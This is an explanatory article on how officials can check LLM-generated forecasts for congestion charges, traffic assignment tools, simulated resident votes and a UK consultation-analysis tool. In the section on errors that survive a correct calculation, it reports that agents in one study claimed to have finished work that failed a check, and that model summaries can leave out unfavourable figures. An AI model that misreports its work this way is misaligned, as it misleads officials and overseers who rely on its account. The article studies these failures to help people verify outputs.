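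The calculation is probably most useful in reverse. If a chatbot predicts that the rise to $12 will cut entries by 25%, the official can solve for the elasticity, which is −1, almost three times the strongest of the Singapore values. At that elasticity the higher toll would raise no extra money, because 75,000 vehicles paying $12 bring in the same revenue as 100,000 paying $9. If the same answer also includes a large increase in revenue, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong.

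### From nothing to $9

A city without a charge cannot use this formula, because a percentage rise from zero is undefined. A chatbot, or a person in a hurry, might make up a small starting toll to get round this, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the toll chosen. With an elasticity of −0.3, the formula gives a 48% cut in entries if the charge rises to $9 from $1, and an 87% cut if it rises from one cent.

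Generalised cost avoids the problem. Suppose that a trip already costs $30 in time, fuel and parking, and the charge raises the total to $39. With an elasticity of −0.5 with respect to generalised cost:

(39 ÷ 30)^−0.5 = 0.877

Trips fall by 12.3%. Here too the inputs are illustrative.

If the toll later rises to $12, generalised cost goes from $39 to $42 and the same elasticity cuts trips by another 3.6%. In the table above, an elasticity of −0.5 cut entries by 13.4% for the same toll increase. Both calculations are correct, but the table's elasticity refers to the toll alone and this one refers to the whole cost of the trip. If a generated paragraph gives only "an elasticity of −0.5", the official has to choose between two forecasts, one nearly four times the other.

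New York's results can help planners choose the elasticity, but only roughly. If private vehicles fell by 18% and a trip used to cost $30, including the value of the driver's time and parking, the elasticity with respect to generalised cost was about −0.76. If the trip cost $20 it was −0.53, and if it cost $50 it was −1.20. Planners therefore need an estimate of what drivers' time and parking are worth before the observed fall is much use to another city.

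Published elasticities for generalised cost are further from zero, such as Santos and Shaffer's −1.32 to −2.10 for London. They divided the percentage change in demand by the percentage change in generalised cost. With the same data, the constant-elasticity formula gives −1.76 instead of −1.32. An official who takes an elasticity from a study, or from a chatbot that cites one, should therefore also check which formula the researchers used.

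### What both sums leave out

The sums count every lost entry the same way, but some drivers only changed the time of their trip. On weekdays the peak toll starts at 5 a.m., and the MTA found that entries increased only in the hour before. They dropped sharply once the peak toll began, and were down nearly 20% between 7 and 9 p.m., its last two hours. A forecast of daily entries would not show these shifts, and a forecast of peak entries alone would include a driver who now arrives at 4:50 a.m. among the cars taken off the road.

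Other drivers change their route. Mori and colleagues describe a study of a Toronto expressway where a flat toll sent so many drivers onto other roads that they blocked access to the expressway at peak times. New York's planners had similarly predicted that lorries would shift to other boroughs. Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) reports that Cornell researchers found no evidence that emissions had moved to neighbouring areas. The anniversary press release reports 7.4% less traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway, well outside the zone. The outcome was better for the city than the planners had forecast, but an elasticity of entries could not have shown this in advance, because it does not measure where the vehicles that stop entering the zone go instead.

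Neither sum allows for exemptions and special rates. The toll drops to $2.25 overnight and rises to $21.60 for the largest lorries during the day. Taxis and app-based cars account for nearly half the miles driven in the zone, according to the analyst Charles Komanoff in the Transportation Research Board slides, and they don't pay the $9 toll. Multiplying New York's daily entries by $9 would therefore greatly overstate its revenue.

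Finally, speed doesn't change in proportion to traffic. In New York, 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone but weekday speeds were only 4% higher, because speed also depends on roadworks, parked vehicles, pedestrians and how far each vehicle drives once inside. SparkyData notes that entries have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis got slower during the 2010s. Komanoff's own traffic model, a spreadsheet with 160,000 equations, estimates that the toll currently raises speeds in the zone by 4.3% and will raise them by 5.8% after it increases to $12, a difference a driver would hardly notice.

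All of this makes it risky to apply one city's results to another. Mori and colleagues simulated a toll of $4.83 to enter central Austin, Texas, letting travellers change their route, destination and means of transport. The simulated toll had a negligible effect on the road network. An official in Austin who asked a chatbot about congestion pricing would probably get an answer about New York and London instead.

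### An article written from memory

LLMpedia's *Congestion pricing* is a specimen of what a model writes without looking anything up. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote it without retrieval for an experimental encyclopedia made entirely by language models, and a notice on the page warns of possible hallucinations. The article names dozens of people, agencies and companies but gives no toll, no percentage and not even the year in which any scheme began. This makes it harder to check than a bad forecast, because there is nothing to recalculate. The official has to look up the claims one at a time:

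| Claim in the article | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm and Singapore use cordon pricing, a charge for crossing a boundary | The Boston Region MPO lists both | Right |
| New York has "proposals" for a charge | The charge began on 5 January 2025 | Right once, but undated |
| The National Bureau of Economic Research has evaluated effects on travel times | Kessler links to one such paper, on New York | Right, but without the place, date or result |
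| City ordinances in New York helped to develop the policy | State law authorised the charge in 2019, and the federal government had to approve it | Wrong for this charge |
| The Swedish Transport Administration oversaw the experiments in Stockholm | Stockholm's charge dates from 2006, and the agency from 2010 | Wrong |
| Leonid Kantorovich advanced queuing theory | He is known for linear programming, a method of allocating resources | Wrong |

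OpenAI released GPT-5-mini in August 2025, seven months after New York's charge began, so the sentence about proposals was already out of date. Retrieval would probably have fixed it. The claim about ordinances could do more harm, because an official might conclude that a city council can introduce a charge by itself. New York needed an act of the state legislature and permission from the Federal Highway Administration, and it then had to defend that permission in court.

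The error about Kantorovich would be embarrassing in a consultant's report but wouldn't change a decision, and an economist would easily spot it. The error about Sweden is harder to spot because the agency exists and does deal with roads, so only someone who checks when it was founded will notice.

### Asking the same question again

An official can test a generated estimate before finding the correct figure by asking the model for it several times in separate conversations. Small differences mean little, because the model picks its words partly at random. But if the predicted fall in traffic is 8% in one answer and 25% in the next, neither figure has a firm basis. Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence, because a model whose training data often repeats that New York's traffic fell by 11% may give 11% for any city, every time.

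The wording of the question can also affect the answer, so the official can ask "how much would a charge cut traffic?" and then, in a new conversation, "what would a charge do to traffic?" To test for anchoring, the pull of a number already mentioned, the official can add "a colleague thinks it would be 5%" to one copy of the question and "a colleague thinks it would be 30%" to another. Both numbers are invented, so if the answers move towards them, the estimate is at least partly a product of the prompt rather than of evidence about traffic.

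Chatbots will also give a range if asked, such as "between 8% and 20%, with 90% confidence". The official shouldn't assume the 90% is accurate, given how little the small models in Moon's experiment responded to a change in the stated threshold. To check it against New York's records, the official could switch off web search, ask for 90% ranges for ten published results newer than the model's training data, and count how many ranges contain the true value. If each range had a 90% chance of containing it and the questions were unrelated, about nine would, and a count of six or fewer would occur in only about one in 80 such tests.

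The test would work better with a mixture of questions on vehicle entries, speeds, revenue and bus passengers than with questions on monthly entries alone, because a model that gets one month's entries wrong will get them all wrong. Even then, the test is likely to overstate how accurate the model would be for the official's own city, since the model's training text contains far more about Manhattan.

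## An assistant connected to a traffic assignment model

A chatbot can run the software that planners already use and report the results, instead of generating a forecast from its training data. *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (Lee, Kim and Sohn, 2026) describes such a system, built for people who have never used a transport model. The system connects a language model to AequilibraE, an open-source program for traffic assignment, which is the step of a travel demand model that calculates which route each trip takes.

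Lee and colleagues' assistant followed two earlier systems. In *TrafficGPT*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023) let ChatGPT call separate programs for traffic data and simulation, and instructed it not to invent data. *Open-TI* (2024) added tools for downloading maps and estimating demand, and made faulty tool calls in about 8% of tests, compared with 19% for TrafficGPT. Lee and colleagues added a component that calculates which changes to a plan would improve it most.

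### A toll on one of two roads

AequilibraE looks for a user equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver can shorten a trip by changing route alone. Suppose that 3,000 drivers an hour travel from a suburb to the centre, either over a bridge or by a longer ring road. The travel times in minutes depend on how many drivers choose each:

bridge time = 10 + bridge drivers ÷ 100

ring road time = 20 + ring road drivers ÷ 100

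If all 3,000 drivers took the bridge, the trip would take 40 minutes, while the empty ring road would take 20. Drivers therefore switch until both routes take 30 minutes, with 2,000 on the bridge and 1,000 on the ring road.

Now the city puts a toll on the bridge. If drivers value an hour at $24, a $2 toll costs them as much as five minutes. In the new equilibrium the bridge must be five minutes quicker than the ring road, which happens when 250 drivers have moved:

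| Toll | Bridge drivers | Ring road drivers | Bridge time | Ring road time | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30 min | 30 min | 90,000 min |
| $2 | 1,750 | 1,250 | 27.5 min | 32.5 min | 88,750 min |
| $4 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 25 min | 35 min | 90,000 min |

The $2 toll saves time overall because the bridge was overused. At $4, too many drivers move to the longer road, and the saving disappears.

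A city has far too many routes to solve this by hand. The software instead minimises a sum that Beckmann and colleagues published in 1956:

Σ ∫ t(u) du, for each road from u = 0 to its number of drivers

Here t(u) is the travel time with u drivers on the road. Moving one driver from the bridge to the ring road changes the sum by the difference between the two roads' travel times, so the sum is smallest when those times are equal. With a toll, t also includes the toll converted to minutes.

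### What "differentiable" adds

The assignment gives the total driving time for one toll. A differentiable assignment also gives the slope, which is how fast the total would change if the toll changed slightly. In the example, each extra dollar deters drivers as much as 2.5 extra minutes on the bridge, and each driver who switches narrows the gap between the routes by 0.02 minutes, so 125 drivers switch for each dollar (2.5 ÷ 0.02). With no toll, the total falls by 1,250 minutes per dollar, so the toll should go up. At $3, the total rises by 625 minutes per dollar, so the toll should come down. The slope is zero at $2, where the total is lowest.

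A planner setting one toll hardly needs slopes, because they could try several prices. With 40 tolls, a program without slopes might change each toll slightly and rerun the assignment, which takes 40 extra runs for every step of the search. Lee and colleagues' method obtains all the slopes from a single equilibrium by solving one more set of linear equations. The slopes hold only while the same roads stay in use.

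The slopes also show only which small changes would improve the current tolls. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games*, tested this on a small network with tolls on three roads. The best tolls removed about 27% of the delay that ideal routing would avoid. Three methods that followed slopes, starting from no tolls, removed only 2.4% because they reached tolls that no small change could improve. An official who receives an "optimal" toll should ask whether the search also started from other tolls.

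### From the official's words to a plan

Lee and colleagues tested road widening, but the sequence would be much the same for tolls. Suppose the official asks for extra road capacity to reduce congestion, with a budget of $250 million. The language model sorts the request into an objective, constraints, available resources and the current state of the network. It then calls tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of describing each tool's inputs and outputs to a model.

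| The language model decides | The software computes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| which network and trips to load | nothing yet | a network ready for assignment |
| to assess today's roads | the user equilibrium | traffic on each road and the total cost |
| to ask for slopes | the effect of widening each road slightly | one slope per road |
| how much to widen each road | whether the plan fits the budget, and an adjusted plan if it doesn't | a plan within the limits |
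| whether to continue | the equilibrium on the widened roads | a new total cost |
| what to present | the best plan so far | the plan and a log of the tool calls |

The total cost is the value of drivers' time plus the cost of construction, so the best plan may leave part of the budget unspent. In the tests, the search stopped when the best result had improved by less than 0.01% in three rounds in a row. The search needed 73 assignments with Claude Opus as the language model. The official then reads the language model's account of the result.

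### What the experiments found

All the tests used Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 junctions and 76 one-way roads. Lee and colleagues compared the full system with three others. One had the same tools but ran them from a command line, one had the assignment software without slopes, and one had to write its own traffic software. Each system ran with four language models.

The first task was calibration. Each road's travel time followed a standard formula:

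t = t₀ × [1 + α × (x ÷ c)^β]

Here t₀ is the time on an empty road, x the traffic and c the capacity, while α and β set how sharply the road slows as it fills. The system had to adjust α and β until the predicted traffic matched counts on 58 congested roads. The second task was to choose which roads to widen. These are the results for the weakest and strongest language models, with the widening task in its harder version, where more trips had several possible routes:

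| Version | Calibration error, GPT-Luna | Calibration error, Claude Opus | Cost of widening plan, GPT-Luna | Cost of widening plan, Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8 vehicles | 8 vehicles | $623m | $621m |
| Same tools, command line | 8 | 8 | $623m | $621m |
| No slopes | 678 | 33 | $717m | $622m |
| No traffic software | 631 | 36 | $1,874m | $625m |

The choice of language model hardly mattered when the system had slopes. Without them, a weak model could produce a very expensive plan, though Claude Opus came within 1% of the best result even when it wrote its own traffic software. In the easier version of the widening task, every plan cost between $371 million and $376 million, but the full system needed 73 to 93 assignments, while the two versions without slopes needed 263 to 1,762.

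In one comparison using Claude Sonnet, the average calibration error was 0.06% with slopes and 1.5% with the assignment software alone. This difference is less important than it looks, because real traffic counts usually vary by more than 1.5% from day to day and all four versions passed the usual test for matching counts. However, the full system was much more consistent, reaching the same error in all five runs. It also needed 1,501 assignments, compared with 344,863 for the version without traffic software.

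The calibrated values of α and β were also wrong, which is a more serious problem. The researchers had invented the "true" values, mostly within 0.05 of the textbook α of 0.15 and within 0.5 of the textbook β of 4, and computed the traffic counts from them. The full system's values were typically off by 0.135 for α and 1.0 for β, so using the textbook values for every road would have been at least about twice as accurate. This can happen because the system had to find 152 values from only 58 counts, and many combinations fit. A model that reproduces today's traffic almost perfectly could therefore still be wrong about how much the ring road slows when a toll sends drivers there.

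Lee and colleagues report no success rate for understanding requests. Every version received the data and a written task, so the experiments don't show how often a language model would misread an official's vaguer wording. Lee and colleagues measured computation by the number of assignments, which leaves out the time and price of running the language model. Larger cities may also be harder to handle. In Li and colleagues' tests of road widening on a Chicago network, an older way of calculating slopes ran out of memory. Lee and colleagues use more compact equations but have not tried them at that scale.

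### A calculated number can still rest on a guess

Another analyst with the same inputs and software version would get the same traffic figures as the connected system, so the figures are not unsupported estimates. Using tested software also avoids a common failure of generated code, which is that it runs but formulates the problem incorrectly. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that a solver could run for 91.1% of a set of complex problems but formulated only 0.5% of the problems correctly.

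The inputs may still be guesses, as with any program a chatbot runs. Suppose the official never says what drivers' time is worth, and the language model enters $24 an hour. If the true value is $12, the $2 toll is worth ten minutes to drivers, 500 of them leave the bridge instead of 250, and the toll saves no time. The report would still recommend $2, based on a calculation. The reviewer needs a list of every input, showing whether each came from the official, a data file or the language model.

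The assignment also takes the number of car trips as fixed. For a charge like New York's, it could predict that drivers would switch to other roads, but not that anyone would take the subway or stay at home. Somebody would first have to estimate how many car trips the charge would prevent, perhaps with an elasticity.

### Errors that survive a correct calculation

The software will find an equilibrium even if the demand data are wrong. The trip table might be ten years old, or contain daily trips that the language model treats as hourly. The reviewer needs the table, with its date, source and units, and a comparison of the model's traffic volumes with counts that the calibration did not use. Lee and colleagues report the fit only for the 58 roads whose counts they supplied.

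The scenario can be wrong even if the data are right. When a user asked Open-TI for a map file of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, it returned the path to a file for the Statue of Liberty. An official would notice a map of New York, but might miss a bridge toll that applies in only one direction or all night. *AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) let a language model set road charges in a simulation, and the model chose roads labelled 43_3 and 43_4. To check such a choice, a reviewer needs a list of everything that differs between the two runs, with street names, directions, hours and prices.

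A vague request can also produce an objective the official did not intend. In the two-road example, "Find the best toll" could mean the $2 toll that reduces driving time the most, or the $8 toll that raises the most revenue but would increase total driving time by 11%. In AgenticMobility, the language model was instructed to reduce delay, but the measure of delay left out the time cars spent waiting to enter the network. The reviewer should see the official's original words next to the formula that the software minimised, including the value it put on time.

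If the language model wrote the formula itself, the reviewer also needs the code. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, found that the written mathematics and the code matched in only 43.2% of generated answers to 3,034 optimisation problems. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, suggest checks that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether a plan gets worse when its budget doubles, or costs money when demand is zero. Their checks caught 56.1% of core errors without flagging any correct model, but a number in the wrong units can pass most of them. Such checks need care with traffic models, where a result that looks absurd may be correct, because widening a road can increase total travel time by drawing drivers onto a bad route.

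Finally, the language model can misdescribe a correct run. It could truthfully write that the $2 toll makes the bridge 8% faster, but leave out that total driving time fell by only 1.4%. It might also omit that every driver is worse off before the city spends the revenue, since either route now takes the equivalent of 32.5 minutes instead of 30. In Xiao and colleagues' simulation, when language models chose both the trips and the charges, the trips they controlled took 6.6% less time than in a run without charges, but daily car time per person was 14.6% higher. Some of the difference existed before charging began, so the charges didn't cause all of it, but a summary could easily include only the 6.6% figure.

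The stated reasons may also be wrong. One simulated traveller left at 07:46:19, but its generated explanation gave the time as 07:49:39. In tests on design software, *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) found that in 22 of 156 runs, agents claimed to have finished although the result failed a check. When the agents had to verify their work, this happened in four or five runs. A reviewer of a traffic forecast needs the software's full output, saved before the language model summarised it, and a run number beside each figure in the summary. Xiao and colleagues' platform keeps much of this record. For each decision, it links the language model's input and output to what the simulator did and what happened next.

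## Chicago and Houston: simulated residents vote on fares, taxes and driver fees

Even with a perfect traffic forecast, officials don't know whether residents will accept a charge. They usually find out from surveys, public hearings or a vote, often late in the process. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) tried to find out earlier by having language models play the residents of Chicago and Houston and vote on how to pay for public transport.

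### The packages and the voters

Each proposal set three charges at one of three levels:

| Charge | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit fare, per trip | $0.75 | $1.25 | $1.75 |
| Sales tax for transit | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Driver fee, per trip | $0 | $0.50 | $1 |

This gives 27 policies, numbered 0 to 26. Policy 12 is Chicago's status quo, with a medium fare, a medium tax and no driver fee.

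A conventional model first predicted the effects of each package. It represents the city as a square grid of streets whose residents travel by car or bus. The tax, fares and fees pay for the buses, so more revenue means better service. When drivers switch to the bus, traffic eases. The researchers calibrated the model to Chicago's transit ridership, transit's share of trips, the transit budget and the share of that budget that fares cover.

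The researchers created one agent for each of Chicago's 77 community areas. Each agent was a separate request to a language model, with instructions to represent that area. The request listed the 27 packages, with the conventional model's travel times and costs per trip by car and by bus. The researchers instructed the language model to consider the area's disposable income, non-essential spending and access to jobs and services, then explain its reasoning and vote.

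The request to the agents also attributed the travel-time estimates to the Chicago Metropolitan Agency for Planning, although they came from the researchers' own model. A city that did this in a real consultation would mislead its residents about the source of its evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether the agency's name affected the votes.

The researchers tried three voting rules, under which agents approved exactly five packages, approved as many as they liked, or ranked their top five. Ranked ballots were counted by instant runoff, in which, if no package has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest drops out, its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot, and the count repeats. When OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the residents, Policy 10 won under all three rules, so the researchers used ranked ballots for the rest of the study. Each area had one vote, regardless of its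 population.

### What the agents chose

The researchers held ten rounds of voting for each version of the experiment:

| Language model | City and information | Winners in ten rounds | Winning sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chicago, no local data | Policy 10 (ten) | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Chicago, with local data | Policy 10 (eight), Policy 11 (two) | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Chicago, one "average" resident | Policy 10 (eight), Policy 11 (two) | 1% |
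| Claude 3.5 | Chicago, no local data | Policy 1 (six), Policy 10 (four) | 0.5% or 1% |
| Claude 3.5 | Chicago, with local data | Policy 1 (eight), Policy 4 (two) | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | Houston, no local data | Policy 2 (ten) | 0.5% |

The researchers compared these winners with the packages that did best in the conventional model. Its main measure is total utility, a score for how well off all travellers are, given their trips and the money they have left. These are its predictions for Chicago:

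| Package | Tax | Fare | Driver fee | Trips by transit | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 12, the status quo | 1% | $1.25 | $0 | 29% | 950 |
| Policy 1 | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 39% | 977 |
| Policy 10 | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 43% | 982 |
| Policy 19, highest total utility | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 46% | 986 |
| Policy 20, best for the worst-off traveller | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1 | 54% | 982 |

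Yan and colleagues conclude that the simulated votes broadly agree with the conventional model, except that the agents want lower taxes. On the model's scale, Policy 10 achieves 91% of the improvement that Policy 19 offers over the status quo, and Policy 1, Claude's usual winner, achieves 76%. But all 18 packages with a driver fee beat the status quo, and one picked at random would achieve 68% of the improvement on average, only slightly less than Policy 1.

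### Ten out of ten

An official who ran the simulation with GPT-4o would see the same package win ten times out of ten, and might tell the council that residents clearly want to keep the 1% tax. With Claude 3.5, the same official would probably report that residents want to halve it. A household that spends $20,000 a year, the example in the agents' instructions, would pay $200 at 1% and $100 at 0.5%. The official could not tell from either set of results that the other supplier's model gives a different answer.

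The ten rounds are also much weaker evidence than ten surveys, because the same model answered the same questions each time with almost no randomness. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

Yan and colleagues point out that the two models had similar preferences on average. The average tax in the agents' first choices was 0.98% with GPT-4o and 0.80% with Claude. But a referendum has to pick one package, and this modest difference was enough to change which one usually won. A council that saw only the winning packages would also wrongly think the simulated residents agreed on the driver fee. Claude's agents split almost evenly between first choices with no fee, a 50-cent fee and a $1 fee, but both of the packages that won had the 50-cent fee.

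When the researchers gave the agents figures on their area's incomes, spending and reliance on transit, the two models' results moved further apart. The average driver fee in the first choices of GPT-4o's agents rose from $0.51 to $0.72, and Policy 10 stopped winning any rounds with Claude. A single GPT-4o agent playing an average Chicagoan produced the same winners, equally often, as 77 agents with local data, although the votes of the 77 were more varied.

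In Houston, GPT-4o's agents chose a lower tax and a higher driver fee than in Chicago. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may be sensitive to local politics, but Houston's agents also saw different travel times and costs, which may explain the change. Researchers could test this by keeping Chicago's numbers and changing only the name of the city. Yan and colleagues did not run Claude for Houston, so they could not tell whether the choice of model would have mattered there too.

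### The benchmark is another model

The conventional model's best package for Houston was Policy 20, which has the same fare and driver fee as the agents' choice but a tax of 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The difference between the two models' results doesn't show what people in Houston want. Residents might reject both packages in a survey because of the $1 driver fee.

The conventional model's predictions also look doubtful. In Chicago, Policies 9 and 10 differ only by a 50-cent driver fee, and the model predicts the fee would cut car trips by 23%. New York's $9 peak charge reduced the number of vehicles entering its zone by 11%. The comparison is rough, since the Chicago fee would apply to every car trip and pay for better buses, but the predicted response still seems far too strong. For Houston, the model predicts that Policy 2 would raise transit's share of trips from 4% to 27%, even though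 the policy halves the sales tax that supports transit. The model fits current ridership in both cities well, but the Sioux Falls tests showed that a good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions.

The agents voted after receiving the model's travel times as facts. If the driver fee speeds up traffic much less than they were told, they based their votes on benefits that residents would not get.

### The case for simulated votes, and the record of traffic forecasts

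Yan and colleagues argue that residents reject the package that conventional planning tools rate as best because the formula behind the rating leaves out much of what they care about. Surveys, hearings and focus groups are slow and expensive, and usually separate from the modelling. A simulated vote could warn planners about likely opposition while they can still change the plan. The interest is practical as well as academic, since Nie also leads a CCAT research project with Yafeng Yin of the University of Michigan, *LLM-Guided Transportation Decision Tools for Planning and Policy*.

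They add that conventional forecasts are often badly wrong. They cite Flyvbjerg and others, who found in 2003 that demand forecasts missed by more than 20% for about 85% of rail projects and half of road projects. They also cite Hartgen's estimate that 20-year forecasts for major roads are likely to be off by at least 30% in either direction.

Later evidence on roads is less damning. McCahill (2019), in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*, summarises a comparison of forecasts with traffic counts for 1,291 projects. The average error was about 17%, down from about 28% in the 1990s, and 95% of the forecasts were within half a lane of traffic. Accuracy varies a good deal by place and type of project. The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* describes a study of more than 2,000 forecasts in Ohio that were only slightly too high, and another of road projects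 in Virginia with a median error of about 40%. It also describes a review of 104 toll projects whose forecasts were too optimistic throughout the first five years of operation. The toll projects are probably the most relevant to a city that plans to spend the revenue from a driver fee.

These errors are a good reason to distrust a single forecast, but they do little to support simulated votes. A traffic forecast predicts how many people will travel, not how they will vote. Researchers know the size of the errors only because somebody counted the traffic afterwards, and nobody has compared these simulated votes with real ones in Chicago or Houston. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest comparing the agents' answers with surveys.

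### How simulated respondents compare with real people

Other researchers have made such comparisons, and the best results come from elections. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election and got every state right except Nevada, where the simulated Democrats won by 0.17%. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's errors for the 2021 Czech election were within the range of errors in late opinion polls. But far more text exists about how different groups vote in national elections than about whether people in one part of Chicago would accept a 50-cent driver fee.

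*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated US voters moved left as a language model added more details to their descriptions, until every state voted Democratic. Yan and colleagues' agents without local data had a similar problem, because the model had to fill in everything about an area from its name.

The averages also look good for travel choices. *TransMode-LLM* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) was about as accurate as standard statistical methods at predicting how people in a travel survey made their trips. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank routes that differed in time and cost, in 768 combinations of circumstances. On average, GPT-4o valued travel time about as highly as people did in earlier studies, but its answers varied less with income than people's do. An official who used it to predict who would pay a driver fee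 could therefore miss much of the difference between rich and poor drivers.

The closest test to a planner's problem concerns affordable housing. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small open models with 843 Americans who had rated a proposed development on a four-point scale. Among the respondents, when the development was an eighth of a mile from home instead of two miles, homeowners' support fell by 0.285 points more than renters' support. Qwen 2.5 14B came close, with a difference of 0.242. The other models were much further off, and one showed a difference in the opposite direction.

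Qwen's result was partly luck, as the figures for each party show:

| Extra fall in support among homeowners | Real respondents | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.242 |

The errors for Republicans and Independents largely cancelled out. Qwen's answers within each group also varied only about a tenth as much as real people's, so a divided neighbourhood would look nearly unanimous. The size of the extra fall depended on question order. It was about 0.06 points when Qwen rated the nearby development first and about 0.43 when it rated the distant one first. The real respondents showed no clear order effect.

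When Cai and colleagues asked three of the models to give reasons before choosing, between 21% and 35% of the answers changed. Yan and colleagues' agents all had to reason before voting, so some of their votes might have been different without that instruction. Another model in Cai and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B, often failed to complete the questionnaire. In one experiment, its only complete sets of answers came from simulated Democrats, so an analyst who routinely deleted incomplete responses would have had no Republicans left.

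Larger models don't necessarily solve these problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, against two large surveys of real people. It compared each model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. For American attitudes, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, and no model did better. For a survey of values in 63 countries, the table predicted about 39% correctly and the models between 17% and 28%. But the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well, especially when asked for it directly.

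The most important finding for planners is that the models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. A team using the models to find the group that felt most strongly about an issue would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases.

This casts doubt on a result that Yan and colleagues find reassuring. As one would expect, their agents for poorer areas tended to oppose higher taxes, and those for areas with fewer cars tended to support driver fees. But a model that relied on stereotypes would produce the same pattern, probably more strongly than real residents would. The pattern is also less stable than the paper suggests. In the published coefficients for GPT-4o's votes, the link between low incomes and opposition to the tax is −0.033 without local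 data. The data add 0.035, which cancels the link, although Yan and colleagues write that the data reinforced it.

Giving a model detailed data about a person does not ensure that it can predict that person's answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real people with "digital twins", models given such data about the same individuals, and found that the twins "largely failed" to reproduce their answers. In *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025), simulated answers to a Chilean survey were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely between questions.

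*From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) also describes a simulation of how opinion changes, with agents built from 514 Germans who had said how likely they were to vote for a party that would phase out new combustion-engine cars. The agents started from the real answers and reconsidered them for 16 simulated quarters, seeing the latest level of support each time. Support rose strongly even when the researchers introduced no news or events. Changing the language of the instructions from German to English, or the wording of the summary, changed how much it rose. One agent stayed at 6, the highest level of support, throughout, but dropped to 4 when the researchers used more neutral wording. An official could easily mistake this drift for a forecast that the phase-out will become popular if the government waits.

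In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss national referendum proposals and asked for a yes or no on each. The models cast their own votes instead of simulating residents. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of cases and Grok in 60.4%. Grok's score is less impressive than it looks, because it voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, and the published figures imply that always voting no would have matched 54% of the results.

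GPT-5.4's score is the strongest evidence here that a model can predict a public vote, but the results were in the news and may have been in its training data. To check for this, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in scores. However, each of the two models he reports in detail had only eight votes after its release, and one model's score fell from 75% to 62.5%. The choice of supplier mattered at least as much as in Chicago.

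*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to validate simulated answers for each procedure and use, because a model's general ability does not guarantee that they are valid. For a driver fee, an official could test whether models from two suppliers predict the result of a local transport survey or ballot, newer than the models' training data, better than a lookup table does. Summarising real residents' consultation responses is a different task, since staff can check a model's summary against the responses. Simulated residents may still help staff find confusing questions before a survey goes out. The survey need not be large, since 400 randomly chosen residents, if they all answered, would measure support for the fee to within about five percentage points.

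## The UK Department for Transport's tool for analysing consultation responses

Officials who consult real residents instead of simulated ones can receive more answers than they have time to read. The UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 public consultations a year, and some bring in more than 100,000 free-text answers. Staff traditionally read the answers, listed the points people made and counted how often each came up. This could take months and use more than half of a consultation's budget.

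The department and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) so that language models could do most of this work. The main evidence on its accuracy is the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which the developers wrote themselves. They published enough detail for readers to question some of their conclusions.

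### From answers to themes

The tool uses Google's Gemini models. It gives a model the background to the consultation, the question and a batch of answers, and prompts it for the main themes. It repeats this several times with the answers in a different order, because a text's position in a long prompt can affect how well a model uses it. It then has the model merge the overlapping lists into one. The tool also lists "golden insights", which are points that few people raise but that could matter for policy.

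Officials and researchers then read a random sample of answers and edit the list of themes. They can reword, merge, split or remove themes, and add any the tool missed. Reviewers said this took them an average of 160 minutes per 100 answers.

Once the list of themes is final, the tool labels every answer with the themes it mentions. The model does this several times for each answer, and a theme counts only if a majority of the runs identify it. Staff can check a sample of the labels, but the department doesn't require it. Staff write the final report themselves and read answers to choose quotations.

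### How a high score can hide a missed concern

The evaluation uses three main measures:

- Recall is the share of the themes found by people that the tool also found.
- Precision is the share of the tool's themes that people agreed were there.
- F₁ combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

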